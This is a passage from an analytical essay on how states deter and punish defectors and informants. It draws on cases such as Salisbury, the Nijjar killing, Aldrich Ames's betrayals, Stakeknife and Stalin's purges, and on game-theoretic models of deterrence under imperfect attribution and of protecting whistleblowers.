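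Expulsions weaken a state's spying because most of the people expelled are intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, who can no longer meet their sources. In July 2022 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Richard Moore, estimated that the expulsion of more than 400 Russian officers had halved Russia's ability to spy in Europe. But the damage fades over time. The 1983 expulsions wrecked the KGB's collection of Western technology in Europe, but by 1991 two new defectors were revealing that the KGB had replaced the officers it lost.

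Expulsions also hurt the government that orders them. Moscow almost always expels an equal number in return, and when it sends replacements, the host has to work out again which of them are spies. In 1985 Denmark's security service recommended expelling eleven KGB officers after the defection of Oleg Gordievsky, who had once worked in Copenhagen. The Danish government let them stay, since it already knew who they were and could watch them. A government that threatens expulsions therefore has the same credibility problem as a state that threatens defectors.

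A state deciding whether to kill a defector might also weigh these losses against those that defections cause. In September 1971, three weeks after the KGB officer Oleg Lyalin defected in London, Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred 15 others from returning, about two-thirds of the Salisbury total. If a killing could prevent even one or two such defections, it might prevent as many expulsions as it provoked. This probably overstates the benefit of killing, because the CIA believed that Britain had planned the 1971 expulsions months earlier and that Lyalin's defection had only strengthened its resolve.

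### Sanctions, exposure and trials

Some penalties come years after the attack. On 4 December 2025, the day Lord Hughes published his report, Britain sanctioned the whole of the GRU and summoned the Russian ambassador. The UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin* also lists eleven officers. Eight of them worked in cyber operations, and the government says the GRU had used malware against Yulia Skripal five years before the poisoning.

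These sanctions came more than seven years after the attack. If a leader discounts the future by 10% a year, for example, a penalty that far off carries less than half the weight of an immediate one. The sanctions also punished much more than the Salisbury attack, including an alleged plot against Ukrainian supermarkets. After nearly four years of war in Ukraine, Britain had few ties with Russia left to cut, so the sanctions probably did Moscow little additional harm.

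Exposure affects the people who carry out the operations. In 2018 journalists published what they said were the real names of the two men who had appeared on television as Petrov and Boshirov. The British government also released photographs of several of the sanctioned officers in 2025, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The United States had already indicted one of them, Boris Antonov, over interference in the 2016 election, so the second exposure may have added little.

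An exposed officer is less useful abroad only if other countries recognise him. Riehle found at least seventeen Soviet officers who turned up in a new country after another had expelled them. In 2014 Poland expelled a Russian military attaché called Eduard Shishmakov. Polish officials later recognised him as Eduard Shirokov, whom Montenegro had linked to an attempted coup. He disappeared without being arrested.

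Prosecution can do a state more harm if the police catch someone. The three men charged over Salisbury are in Russia, so the charges mainly keep them from travelling. Riehle describes how British police arrested five people with Bulgarian identities in February 2023 and accused them of gathering information for Russia and helping it prepare possible abductions. A state that hires outsiders loses fewer trained officers when an operation fails, but the outsiders owe it little loyalty and may talk in exchange for a shorter sentence.

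Even a convicted agent may not serve his full sentence. A German court sentenced Vadim Krasikov to life in prison for shooting a former Chechen commander in Berlin in 2019, but Russia got him back in a large prisoner exchange in August 2024. A state that can retrieve its killers this way loses less than their sentences suggest, and its next recruit has less to fear from arrest.

Killing people who have been exchanged, as Russia tried to do with Skripal, could in principle make future exchanges harder to negotiate. Suppose a government values the safe return of an agent at 10. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the other side will later kill the agent, the exchange is worth 7, and it will give up less in return. The 2024 exchange shows that the Salisbury attack did not end such bargaining. Most people who leave in an exchange want to get out of prison, and may accept some later danger to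 do so.

### The assassins who defected

The KGB's most damaging exposures came from two of its own assassins, who revealed the killings they had been sent to carry out. A state that sends someone to kill in secret gives that person valuable information to betray.

In February 1954, Soviet state security sent Nikolai Khokhlov to Frankfurt to organise the killing of Georgi Okolovich, a leader of an anti-Soviet émigré group. Khokhlov instead went to Okolovich's flat and told him about the plan. He then defected to the Americans and described the operation at a press conference in April. Okolovich survived, and the plot against this obscure exile became public evidence of Moscow's methods. Khokhlov fell gravely ill from poisoning in 1957 but recovered.

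Bogdan Stashinsky killed Lev Rebet in Munich on KGB orders. Two years later, again on orders, he killed Stepan Bandera, the best-known Ukrainian nationalist leader in exile, in the same city, and the KGB gave him a medal. In August 1961, the day before East Germany closed the border in Berlin, he and his East German wife crossed to the western side of the city, and he confessed to both killings.

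A West German court tried him in public in 1962. It sentenced him to only eight years because it treated him as an accomplice and held the Soviet leaders who had given the orders chiefly responsible. That leniency may also have been useful, because an assassin who expects a life sentence has no reason to confess but might do so if he expects a few years in prison and then protection.

Stashinsky also knew better than almost anyone that the KGB killed its enemies abroad, and he defected anyway. Under the earlier rule, he probably saw a far higher probability of punishment than an ordinary officer would, but that risk did not outweigh what he hoped to gain by leaving or what he feared if he stayed.

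The risk of betrayal grows with each operation. Suppose every killing needs three people who know the truth, and each has a 2 percent chance of ever revealing it. One killing has a 94 percent chance of staying secret. If ten killings each involve different people, the chance that all stay secret is only 55 percent. Using the same three people each time would avoid this increase in risk, but a single defector could then expose all ten killings, as Stashinsky exposed two.

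According to Riehle, the two defections restrained the KGB because sensational reports in the Western press forced the Soviet government to reconsider the international repercussions of assassination. This is plausible, but the publicity was probably not the only cause. Soviet courts had already become much less harsh after Stalin's death in 1953. Of the 167 people on the KGB's 1979 wanted list who were under a death sentence, only 24 had been sentenced after 1955.

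The KGB also became more selective about killing but did not give it up entirely. When Andropov told Kalugin to leave the old defectors alone, he added that he would approve the execution of two others, Lyalin and Yuri Nosenko, if the KGB could find them. Khokhlov was still on the wanted list in 1979, 25 years after he defected.

The publicity from Stashinsky's confession and trial dismayed Soviet leaders, even though it could help them deter others. Nobody had taken Rebet's death as a warning until then. Émigrés and KGB officers now learned that the Soviet state could kill without leaving an obvious trace. Either Soviet leaders thought the extra deterrence was worth less than the damage abroad, or they had wanted Rebet and Bandera dead more than they had wanted to frighten others.

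### When can the country of refuge deter the killers?

A government that shelters defectors threatens to retaliate against any state that kills them. Like a state's threats against defectors, this threat depends on people finding out who was responsible.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies deterrence when attacks are hard to attribute, with several potential attackers and one defender. It is about cyberattacks, so applying its results to the killing of defectors is an inference. In both cases, the defender often can't tell who attacked and may not even realise that an attack has taken place.

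In the model, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees some evidence, which can mislead in three ways. The defender may miss a real attack, see an attack where there was none, or blame the wrong attacker. Retaliating against the guilty attacker is worth y to the defender, a number between 0 and 1. Retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1, which is a loss. The defender therefore retaliates only if

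probability that the suspect is guilty > 1 − y

If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure. An attacker weighs the gain from attacking against how much the attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation.

The main result is that one notorious attacker makes it harder to blame any of the others. Suppose states A and B hunt exiles in the same country and kill equally often, and the host government retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who is responsible. B kills someone and leaves evidence that is six times as likely if B did it as if A did. The host puts the probability of B's guilt at 6/7, or 86 percent, and retaliates. If A instead killed three times as often as B, the same evidence would make the probability only 6/9, or 67 percent, and B would escape retaliation.

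If state A kills defectors more often, the host country can be less sure that B is responsible for any particular killing, so B has less reason to hold back. If B then kills more often, the host can be less sure about A as well. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they generally attack more. They also show that an attacker that can imitate another prefers to imitate a notorious one. American officials say that the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, after North Korea had become known for its own hacking.

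Other states' attacks probably provide less cover for killing most defectors than for breaking into computer networks. Many countries might want to break into an American company's computers, but few would want to kill a retired Russian colonel, so his own government is the obvious suspect. A state has better cover when the victim has other enemies, or when it hires a gang that also kills for its own reasons.

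### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that whether a host country deters more killings by detecting more of them depends on what kind of attack it learns to detect.

In one example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran has to be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Evidence pointing to Israel is right 76 percent of the time, and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates in both cases. This deters some attacks by each country.

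Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. It can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel to 67 percent. That is too low to punish Israel, so Israel also attacks whenever it can. Iran now detects more attacks than before but retaliates against none of them.

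A similar thing could happen if doctors became better at recognising poisonings but no better at tracing the poison. Some deaths that once passed as heart attacks would now count as murders by an unknown state. If these murders resembled the work of a state that the government already knew how to identify, the government could hesitate over cases it would previously have acted on.

Seeking too much certainty can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States retaliates when an attack appears to come from North Korean servers, even though this might be a false alarm. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code makes the Americans certain that North Korea attacked, but when the code is missing, they begin to doubt it and retaliate only a third of the time instead of two-thirds. The probability of an attack rises from 25 to 33 percent.

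Novichok could have the same effect as that piece of code. It pointed so strongly to Russia that a government might come to expect equally strong evidence in later cases. If a defector is then shot with an ordinary gun, the government's lawyers may ask why Moscow would not have used its nerve agent. Russia could exploit this by using weapons that anyone can buy.

Deterrence also gets stronger, without this drawback, if the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks that it can trace to the right attacker. For example, a coroner who can rule out murder in an ordinary death helps deter killers, because the government can be more confident about the suspicious deaths that remain.

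Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model, adding a harsher form of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an uncertain defender may use the mild penalty where it would otherwise have used the severe one. For example, a government that can always expel three diplomats can easily look firm without imposing serious sanctions, and foreign states can predict that it will do so.

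One remedy is for the defender to commit to a response in advance, which in the model makes every attacker less aggressive. The defender gains most by threatening attackers that it can identify easily or that a slightly higher chance of punishment would stop. These are not necessarily its most aggressive enemies, and a state that is already isolated may not be the easiest to influence or the best one to threaten next. The defender should not promise to be tougher in every case, because it would then punish more innocent states on weak evidence.

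Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure enough of the culprit. Real governments may be sure and still prefer to do nothing, especially if the suspected state is a valuable partner.

### India and the killing of Hardeep Singh Nijjar

In June 2023 gunmen killed Hardeep Singh Nijjar outside a Sikh temple in Surrey, British Columbia. Nijjar campaigned for an independent Sikh state, and India had designated him a terrorist. Although he was not a defector, his case shows how differently governments can treat two states accused of killing someone abroad.

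In September 2023 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told Parliament that credible intelligence linked the Indian government to the killing. India called the charge absurd. The two countries expelled each other's diplomats, and a year later India recalled its high commissioner, Sanjay Verma, after Canada named him and several colleagues as "persons of interest", according to *Diplomatic sound of silence* (Subramanian, 2026). Canada's allies did not expel Indian diplomats in sympathy, though they had expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury.

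The quarrel lasted about two years. Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau in March 2025, kept security disputes separate from the rest of Canada's relationship with India. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended a summit in Canada that year, and Carney visited India in March 2026 (Raj, *No India role in Nijjar killing*, 2026). In an interview posted in October, India's new high commissioner, Dinesh Patnaik, called the rupture "a blip" and asked where the evidence was (Prokerala, *'Where is the evidence?' Indian envoy asks Canada over Nijjar case*, 2026).

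The evidence made public so far points most clearly to organised crime. In July 2026 American prosecutors charged Lawrence Bishnoi, a gang leader in an Indian prison, and his alleged lieutenant Goldy Brar with ordering Nijjar's killing. CTV News' *24 arrested around world for crimes including Nijjar killing in BC* describes an indictment of 37 people, most of it about extortion, drugs and other violence. It does not mention involvement by Indian officials. Canada's federal police, the RCMP (2026), likewise blamed the gangs for Nijjar's death in a statement that did not mention the Indian government.

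Some newspapers took this to mean that Canada had cleared India. Raj's article, for instance, opens by claiming that the police investigation of the killing had found no evidence against Indian officials. But the RCMP's deputy commissioner, Lisa Moreland, was talking only about the organised-crime investigation and its charges when she said that "nothing has come out today to link the Indian government". Canada's own murder investigation is separate and was still under way, as IANS' *No Evidence Linking Indian Officials in Nijjar Killing* (2026) notes despite its headline. An indictment of a gang also can't show whether somebody else asked the gang to act.

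The results of Baliga and colleagues apply more directly here than in the Skripal case. A gang that kills for money and publicity is a plausible culprit in its own right, so its notoriety would help hide the role of any government that hired it. Once a prime minister has accused a government, a gang can also kill that government's enemies and expect some people to blame the state.

The gang had much less reason than a government to hide, because it has no diplomatic relations to lose and people who fear it pay it money. After a shooting at the Vancouver home of an Indian actor and singer in November 2023, Bishnoi claimed responsibility on Facebook and warned that "no one can save you from us". The gang's losses from being identified resemble those in the column for broken relations in the three-option example, where acknowledgement is the best choice.

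Several differences could explain why Russia faced much heavier consequences than India. Novichok was far clearer evidence of a state's involvement than the guns that killed Nijjar, and the Litvinenko case already counted against Russia. Canada never published the intelligence behind its accusation. Western governments also wanted India as a trading partner and a counterweight to China. These explanations are hard to separate because the evidence against India was weaker and India was also more useful to the West. If usefulness matters even partly, being identified does the least harm to states that have already lost most of their foreign ties and to states that others need as partners.

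Other activists have continued to face threats. In 2026 five United Nations human rights experts wrote to the Canadian government about Moninder Singh, an activist whom police had repeatedly warned of plots to murder him. They were concerned that India might be behind the threats, according to Global News' *UN rapporteurs concerned India may be behind threats to Canadian activist*.

Four Indian nationals charged in Canada in May 2024 with murdering Nijjar are due to stand trial in British Columbia in March or April 2027. Patnaik has promised that India will act against anyone in India whom the evidence implicates. If the trial produces evidence against Indian officials, Canada will have to decide whether to reopen the dispute with a government with which it has only just repaired relations.

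## How does punishing informants expose what the state knows?

When an officer defects, the state knows whom to punish, and the adversary no longer has a secret source to protect. An informant is still working for the state while secretly passing on information, so the state has to find them first. When it arrests one, the adversary learns that it has lost a source, that the source's latest reports may have been false, and that the state has some way of finding informants, which could be a surveillance team, a broken code or an informant of its own.

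If a state identifies informants through a source of its own, punishing them puts that source in danger. The KGB faced this problem in 1985.

### Ames and the arrests of 1985

Aldrich Ames headed the CIA branch responsible for counterintelligence in Soviet operations, which checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and safe. In April 1985, worried about debts, he took a letter to the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he asked for $50,000 in the letter and told the KGB about two or three Soviets who had offered to spy for the CIA. The CIA believed the KGB had sent these volunteers, so Ames thought he was selling nothing of value. He got the money in May.

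On 13 June Ames went much further and handed over between five and seven pounds of CIA messages, although nobody had asked him to or promised him more money. The messages identified more than ten of the most important people reporting to the CIA and the FBI on Soviet activities. He did this partly to protect himself, because a CIA source inside the KGB might hear about him and report him.

The CIA learned in September 1985 that the KGB had arrested a source in Moscow. In October it heard that another, who had gone home on leave from a European post in August, had never returned. In January 1986 it found out that the Soviet authorities had seized a third in November. The Soviet Union later executed all three. One CIA officer told the committee that the KGB was "wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon". According to Time, the Soviet Union executed ten of the agents lost in this period and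 imprisoned many others.

The KGB had to lure some of these informants home before it could arrest them. Valery Martynov, an FBI source, worked in the KGB's Washington station, where Viktor Cherkashin was chief of counterintelligence. Cherkashin spent months looking for a pretext for sending Martynov home that would not alarm him. In November 1985, the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko changed his mind and returned to the Soviet embassy, and Cherkashin arranged for Martynov to accompany him to Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *How KGB Kept Ames' Role Secret* (1997) reports that Paul Redmond, a Soviet specialist at the CIA, saw Martynov board the plane on television and told colleagues, "I don't like the looks of this." The KGB arrested Martynov when he landed.

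### What a run of arrests gives away

A single arrest has many possible explanations, such as a careless spy or a lucky surveillance team. In 1985 the CIA could also blame Edward Lee Howard, whom it had dismissed two years earlier. He had sold the KGB what he knew about operations in Moscow, and he fled the United States in September. But Howard had not known about the three sources whose arrests the CIA discovered that autumn and winter. The Senate committee counted more than 20 compromised operations, and Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half of them.

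A hypothetical example shows why the timing mattered. Suppose an agency has 20 sources in a country, and each has a 5 percent chance of being arrested through bad luck in any year. The agency expects to lose about one a year. Its chance of losing five or more in one year through bad luck alone is about 1 in 400. Over five years, however, it expects to lose four or five. If the state arrested the same five people one a year, the agency would have no reason to suspect a traitor.

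The CIA suspected that something was badly wrong but was slow to find the cause. It tested whether the KGB was reading its communications, and in January 1986 it sharply reduced the number of people who could see its Soviet cases. A senior official reviewed the failures and concluded that problems within each case could explain its loss. New sources then seemed to survive, which later led some officers to think that whatever had caused the losses had stopped. Ames passed a polygraph test in May 1986, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

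The KGB's haste alerted the CIA almost immediately, but the KGB kept its source, Ames, for more than eight years. The new restrictions barely affected him, because he had left the Soviet division for Italian lessons the previous autumn and was about to be posted to Rome.

### The slower options

Ames had expected the KGB to protect him. In an interview that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published with its report, he said he thought any competent service would take the cases one by one, move each person away from secrets, investigate, and find another way to account for the arrest. He told another interviewer, in a transcript held by the National Security Archive, that he had expected "a much lower key" response, with people transferred to places like Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Instead, he followed the arrests through newspapers and office talk, and they frightened him.

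Transferring an informant stops most of the leak without an arrest, but it can also warn him that he is under suspicion. In May 1985 the GRU told Sergei Bokhan, a colonel in Greece who had spied for the CIA for ten years, to come home, saying his son was having trouble at a military academy. Bokhan didn't believe it and fled to the United States. A state that acts too gently can lead an informant to defect, and it then has to find him abroad.

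The KGB could have left the informants in place and fed them false information. The Los Angeles Times reports that former officers on both sides think the CIA might never have noticed its losses if the KGB had done this for several years, or had turned the sources against the Americans. But false information is believable only when mixed with true information, which the KGB hated to release. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) explains that officers who approved a harmless document for release feared that a superior would later decide it had been secret. Ames thought they were afraid of being "shot for treason".

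Staggering the arrests would have required fewer invented explanations, but the remaining informants would have kept informing. Suppose each of ten informants passes on secrets worth 1 a year, and the source who named them is worth 60 to the state. If arresting all ten at once raises the chance of losing that source by 25 percentage points, the expected loss is 15. The state would lose only 10 by waiting a year, so it should wait. If the source is worth only 30, the expected loss from immediate arrests falls to 7.5, and the state should arrest all ten at once.

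Ames gave the KGB his most valuable information in the first year, but it still seems to have had good reason not to expose him. That autumn it told him it had set aside another $2 million for him, which it would hardly have done if it thought he had little left to offer.

The KGB did try to disguise individual arrests. After seizing Sergei Motorin, who had spied for the FBI in Washington, it made him call a woman he had known there and tell her all was well. When it arrested Leonid Polishchuk, another CIA source, it spread a story among its own staff that a surveillance team had happened to see an American hiding money for him in a fake rock. Martynov, who was still free in Washington, passed the story to the FBI.

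From 1986 the KGB ran a larger campaign to explain the losses, which Orleans reconstructs from public sources. An anonymous "KGB officer", whom the CIA later judged fictitious, sent letters claiming that the KGB had penetrated the CIA's Moscow station by technical means. In 1987 a real officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, pretended to volunteer as a spy. He gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the sources arrested in 1985 and 1986, along with their fates, and attributed every loss to brilliant Soviet surveillance and clumsy American methods.

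Zhomov's cover story, like those Joseph and Malis describe, gave the audience another explanation for something it could already see. It could also have deterred people, because a Soviet officer who heard that KGB surveillance caught everybody would have thought detection very likely.

To make Zhomov convincing, the KGB risked using him even though he was a staff officer who knew a great deal, and it let him hand over accurate information about its plans. It had traditionally avoided doing either. So the obstacles to a slower approach in 1985 were real, but the KGB could overcome them when its leaders wanted to.

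### Why Moscow hurried

Ames's handler, whom he knew as Vlad, apologised to him when they met in Rome in October 1986. In Ames's account, Vlad said the matter had gone to the highest levels and that "we argued against it and we lost". The New York Review of Books attributes the orders to the Politburo, perhaps to Mikhail Gorbachev. Vlad's words are weak evidence of who gave the order, because a handler who wants an agent to keep working has reason to blame somebody else, but they are better evidence that the KGB officers closest to the case understood the danger. Ames believed the promise that it would never happen again and went on spying.

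Cherkashin blames Vladimir Kryuchkov, then head of KGB foreign intelligence. Several embarrassing defections had weakened Kryuchkov, and Cherkashin told the Los Angeles Times that Kryuchkov used the arrests to convince the Soviet leadership that he had the problem under control. "He didn't care about Ames, or me, or anything except Kryuchkov," Cherkashin said. But Cherkashin had a grievance. *Spy Handler*, Ehrman's (2005) review of Cherkashin's memoir of the same name, says he believed the KGB's leaders sidelined him because his successes had revealed how many American agents worked under them.

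The Cipher Brief article on Russian assassinations gives an explanation closer to deterrence, arguing that so many officers were spying for the Americans that the Soviet services had to make an example of them. The article cites Cherkashin in support, but in his 1997 interview he attributed the haste to Kryuchkov's ambition.

Both motives may have been at work, but deterrence explains the executions better than it explains the rush to make arrests. Executions in 1988 would have frightened an officer tempted to inform in 1990 at least as much as executions in 1986. But a chief who might lose his job within months needed arrests immediately, so Kryuchkov's interests could easily have differed from those of Soviet intelligence.

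### Protecting people who report

The KGB needed to act on what Ames told it without letting the CIA work out that it had a source. Authorities who rely on whistleblowers have the same problem. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses it with a model of three players: an authority, an official who may be corrupt, and a witness who knows whether the official is corrupt.

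The authority first commits to how likely it is to intervene with and without a report of corruption. The official then decides whether to be corrupt and commits to a threat against the witness. The official can't see what the witness reports but can see whether the authority intervenes, so the threat is to punish the witness if it does. Finally, the witness decides what to report.

Suppose the authority intervenes with probability 0.6 after a report and never without one. The official can then infer from any intervention that the witness talked, so reporting raises the witness's expected punishment by 0.6 times the retaliation. Even a savage threat is no burden to the official if it works, because the witness stays silent, no intervention follows, and the official never has to carry out the threat.

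Now suppose the authority also intervenes with probability 0.2 when nobody has reported anything. A silent witness then already faces an expected loss of 0.2 times the retaliation, so reporting adds only 0.4 times. The table shows how this can change the witness's decision. In this example, the official threatens the witness with a loss of 25 from retaliation, and an intervention is worth 20 to a witness who reported and nothing to one who kept quiet.

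| Chance of intervention | Expected gain from reporting | Expected retaliation after reporting | Expected retaliation after silence | Retaliation added by reporting | The witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 after a report, 0 without | 12 | 15 | 0 | 15 | Stays silent |
| 0.6 after a report, 0.2 without | 12 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Reports |

A corrupt official could still silence this witness by threatening retaliation greater than 30. But the threat now has a downside for the official, who would have to carry it out one time in five against somebody who had kept quiet.

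Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this blurring of the signal *garbling*. In the example, it requires the authority to investigate one in five of the officials whom nobody has accused, including honest ones. The authority can keep that share down by not acting on some accusations, because the witness's protection depends on the ratio between the probabilities of investigation with and without an accusation, here three to one. If the authority acted on every report, it would have to investigate a third of the unaccused officials to keep the same ratio. Acting on only 60 percent of reports brings that down to a fifth.

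Their practical advice follows from the same ratio. An authority that receives no complaints can't tell whether there is no corruption or everyone is too scared to report it. It should start with a ratio low enough to get people complaining, even if it rarely intervenes, and then raise both probabilities in proportion, for example from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.6 and 0.2. As long as the official's behaviour stays the same, so does the witness's choice, because the expected gain and the added retaliation both quadruple. If complaints then fall, the authority has reason to think that corruption has fallen rather than that witnesses have become more afraid.

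In these terms, the KGB's policy in 1985 had hardly any garbling. It arrested most of the people Ames had named and few others, so the arrests pointed to a source with access to all the cases. The KGB could have blurred the pattern by arresting loyal officers at random, but leaving some of the named people alone for a while would have harmed the agency far less. The model assumes that the authority can commit to such restraint in advance. Kryuchkov had made no such commitment, and he had a list of traitors and his job was at risk.

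The CIA can also expose what it knows by acting on an informant's warning. If nothing else could explain the action, the KGB can start listing the people who had that information.

### Punishing the wrong people

Intervening against people whom nobody has accused helps a witness because it weakens the link between reporting and retaliation. A state that wants to deter informants needs that link to be strong, but weakens it whenever it punishes someone who never informed.

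The rule given earlier for defection, G > p × L, assumes that loyal people are safe. If a loyal person also faces a chance of punishment, p₀, someone informs if

G > (p − p₀) × L

With L at 100, suppose an informant has a 60 percent chance of punishment and a loyal person has none. Informing adds 60 to the expected loss, so a person who would gain 50 stays loyal. If the state also punishes one loyal person in five, informing adds only 40, and the same person informs. (A later question is whether such a state also drives loyal people to leave.)

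Informants are rare, so even a careful investigation can lead a service to punish mostly innocent people. Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000 officers are informants, and an investigation convicts 80 percent of the informants and 5 percent of the other officers. The service then punishes 8 informants and about 50 loyal officers. Yet the threat remains strong, because informing still raises an officer's chance of punishment from 5 to 80 percent.

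If impatient leaders then demand more convictions, investigators may accept weaker evidence. Suppose they now convict 90 percent of the informants and 30 percent of the loyal officers. They catch one more informant but punish about 250 more loyal officers. Informing now raises an officer's risk of conviction by only 60 percentage points, so the harsher search deters informing less than the careful one.

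However, a mistaken execution frightens officers as much as a correct one if they think the victim was guilty. Family and friends may know the victim was innocent, and the adversary knows who was working for it. If the state shoots one officer for a leak that another caused, the real informant, whom it most needed to frighten, learns that investigators blamed the wrong person and may have closed the case.

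### Executions in Iran

Iran has announced several executions for spying since its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. In August 2026 the authorities said they had executed Omid Behzad and Pouria Safoot for sending coordinates, images and other information about military and security sites to channels linked to the Mossad. Ynetnews' *Iran executes 2 men accused of spying for Mossad* (2026) adds that nobody could independently verify these claims.

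On 19 September the judiciary's news agency, Mizan, announced the hanging of Hossein Pedaran. According to Reuters' *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel's Mossad, judiciary says* (2026), Mizan said that the Supreme Court had upheld his death sentence and that he had spied for money. According to the official account in Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026), the Mossad trained Pedaran, and he gave it personal information about military personnel and details of missile sites in Isfahan province, which Israel attacked during the war. He also reportedly confessed that the Mossad's officers most wanted to know where Iran launched its missiles from.

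Such an announcement tells potential informants the offence, the motive and the penalty, but it probably tells Israel much less. An intelligence service usually suspects an arrest when a source stops responding, so the state has already disclosed the damaging information before it hangs the prisoner. A state that holds a prisoner for months before announcing anything can also use that time to question them and look for others. If the account of the confession is true, Israel can learn from it that Iran knows what the Mossad was asking about, but Israel could have assumed that once Iran was holding the man the Mossad had asked.

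It is much harder to know whether the executed men were informants. Human rights groups, including Amnesty International, have long accused Iran of convicting alleged spies in grossly unfair trials, often in closed courts and based on confessions obtained through torture. Forced confessions are poor evidence because innocent people make them too. If, for example, torture made 90 percent of guilty prisoners and 60 percent of innocent ones confess, a confession would raise the probability of guilt from 10 percent to only 14 percent. Officials whose missile sites have just been bombed may also be under pressure to produce a culprit.

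Israel knows which of the executed men, if any, worked for it, but an Iranian engineer or officer has to guess. If he thinks they were innocent, he may conclude that the state is bad at finding real informants, which lowers his estimate of p. He may also conclude that it is willing to hang people like him who have done nothing, which raises his estimate of p₀. Either conclusion weakens the threat by reducing the extra danger he sees in informing.

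### Stakeknife

Non-state groups have also killed informants to warn others. The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had an internal security unit that interrogated suspected informants. The IRA killed many of those the unit judged guilty and often left their bodies by a roadside as a visible warning.

The British Army had an agent inside that unit, code-named Stakeknife. Newspapers identified him in 2003 as Freddie Scappaticci, who denied it and died in 2023. Operation Kenova, a police investigation into the case, concluded in its 2024 interim report that his work as an agent had probably led to more deaths than it prevented. Its final report, in December 2025, linked him to 14 murders and 15 abductions.

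Like the authority in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, Stakeknife's handlers risked exposing their informant by acting on what he told them. He could warn them that the IRA's internal security unit was holding someone it might soon kill. But if soldiers rescued the people he warned about and hardly anyone else, the IRA would soon ask who had known where they were. Operation Kenova found that the security forces failed to prevent some murders they could have stopped, partly to protect agents.

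A British agent in this unit undermined the IRA's whole system of punishment. Members who obeyed the IRA's rules depended on investigators to tell loyal people from informers, and one of the investigators was an informer. Like Ames, he was safer when suspicion fell on somebody else.

The IRA also took decades to admit some mistakes. It shot Anthony Braniff as an informer in 1981 and acknowledged only in 2003 that he had not been one. Until then, anybody who believed the accusation could take his death as evidence that the IRA found its informers, while British handlers, who knew who was working for them, could infer that it was guessing.

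## When does the threat push people to defect instead?

A state weakens its threat when it punishes a few innocent people along with the guilty, and if it kills hundreds of loyal officers, it may drive some of the survivors to the adversary.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why a deterrent threat needs assurance. A guard who threatens to shoot anyone who takes another step will stop people only if they believe he won't shoot them for standing still. A state that hunts defectors likewise promises, usually implicitly, not to harm officers who stay loyal.

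The rule for informing in a service that punishes innocent people, G > (p − p₀) × L, also applies to defecting, where p is the chance of punishment after leaving and p₀ is the chance after staying. Suppose a hypothetical officer would gain 20 (G) by leaving and lose 100 (L) if killed. If the state kills three defectors in ten and leaves loyal people alone, the expected loss from leaving is 30, so the officer stays.

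Then a purge raises the danger of staying to 0.4. The expected loss from staying is now 40, which is 10 more than from leaving, so the officer leaves. A colleague who expects life abroad to be no better, or even slightly worse, also leaves. To keep the first officer by threat alone, the state would have to catch more than six defectors in ten, twice as many as before. A harsher penalty would strengthen the incentive to leave if it applied to those who stay as well as those who defect. With L at 200, the difference in expected loss would be 20 instead of 10.

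### The officers whom Stalin recalled

During Stalin's Great Purge, the secret police (NKVD) executed many of its own officers. Spartacus Educational's *Alexander Orlov* reports that by the summer of 1937 Moscow had recalled more than forty intelligence agents from abroad.

Riehle (2020), in *Yezhovshchina-Era Defectors, 1937–1940*, studies eight intelligence officers who escaped. Six of them broke with the Soviet Union within twelve months in 1937 and 1938. They were mostly civil war veterans with fifteen or more years of service, and they had stayed loyal while Stalin took control. They left once the purge had killed many of their colleagues and threatened them and their families.

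Ignace Reiss, an officer in Paris, refused to go home in the summer of 1937 and wrote to the Soviet embassy that he no longer supported Stalin. According to Spartacus Educational, Stalin ordered him killed as a warning to other officers. An NKVD team killed Reiss in Switzerland on 4 September.

The warning was clear, yet Walter Krivitsky defected in Paris that same autumn. In June 1938 Genrikh Lyushkov, the NKVD chief in the Soviet Far East, fled to the Japanese. Gazur (2001) writes in *Alexander Orlov* that Moscow had recalled Lyushkov in the same way it had recalled colleagues whom it then killed.

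Alexander Orlov, who ran the NKVD's operations in Spain, left a month later. He explained why in 1955 testimony to American senators, published as the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Testimony of Alexander Orlov* (1962). Moscow had ordered him to board a Soviet ship in Antwerp to meet an important man "whom you know personally". Orlov and his staff took this for a trap. He met his wife and daughter in France instead and fled to North America.

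Orlov had learned in detail how the NKVD killed Reiss, so he understood the danger of defecting, but he thought boarding the ship was more dangerous. The year before, Moscow had offered him twelve bodyguards, supposedly because the enemy planned to kidnap him. He assumed the bodyguards would kill him and picked ten German communists to guard him instead. Even if the offer was sincere, he no longer trusted Moscow enough to be reassured by it.

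The main evidence for Orlov's motives is his own account, which is not very reliable. His biographer Boris Volodarsky, cited in Reviews in History, warns that many histories of Soviet espionage depend heavily on Orlov's writings. But Riehle finds the same fear across the whole group.

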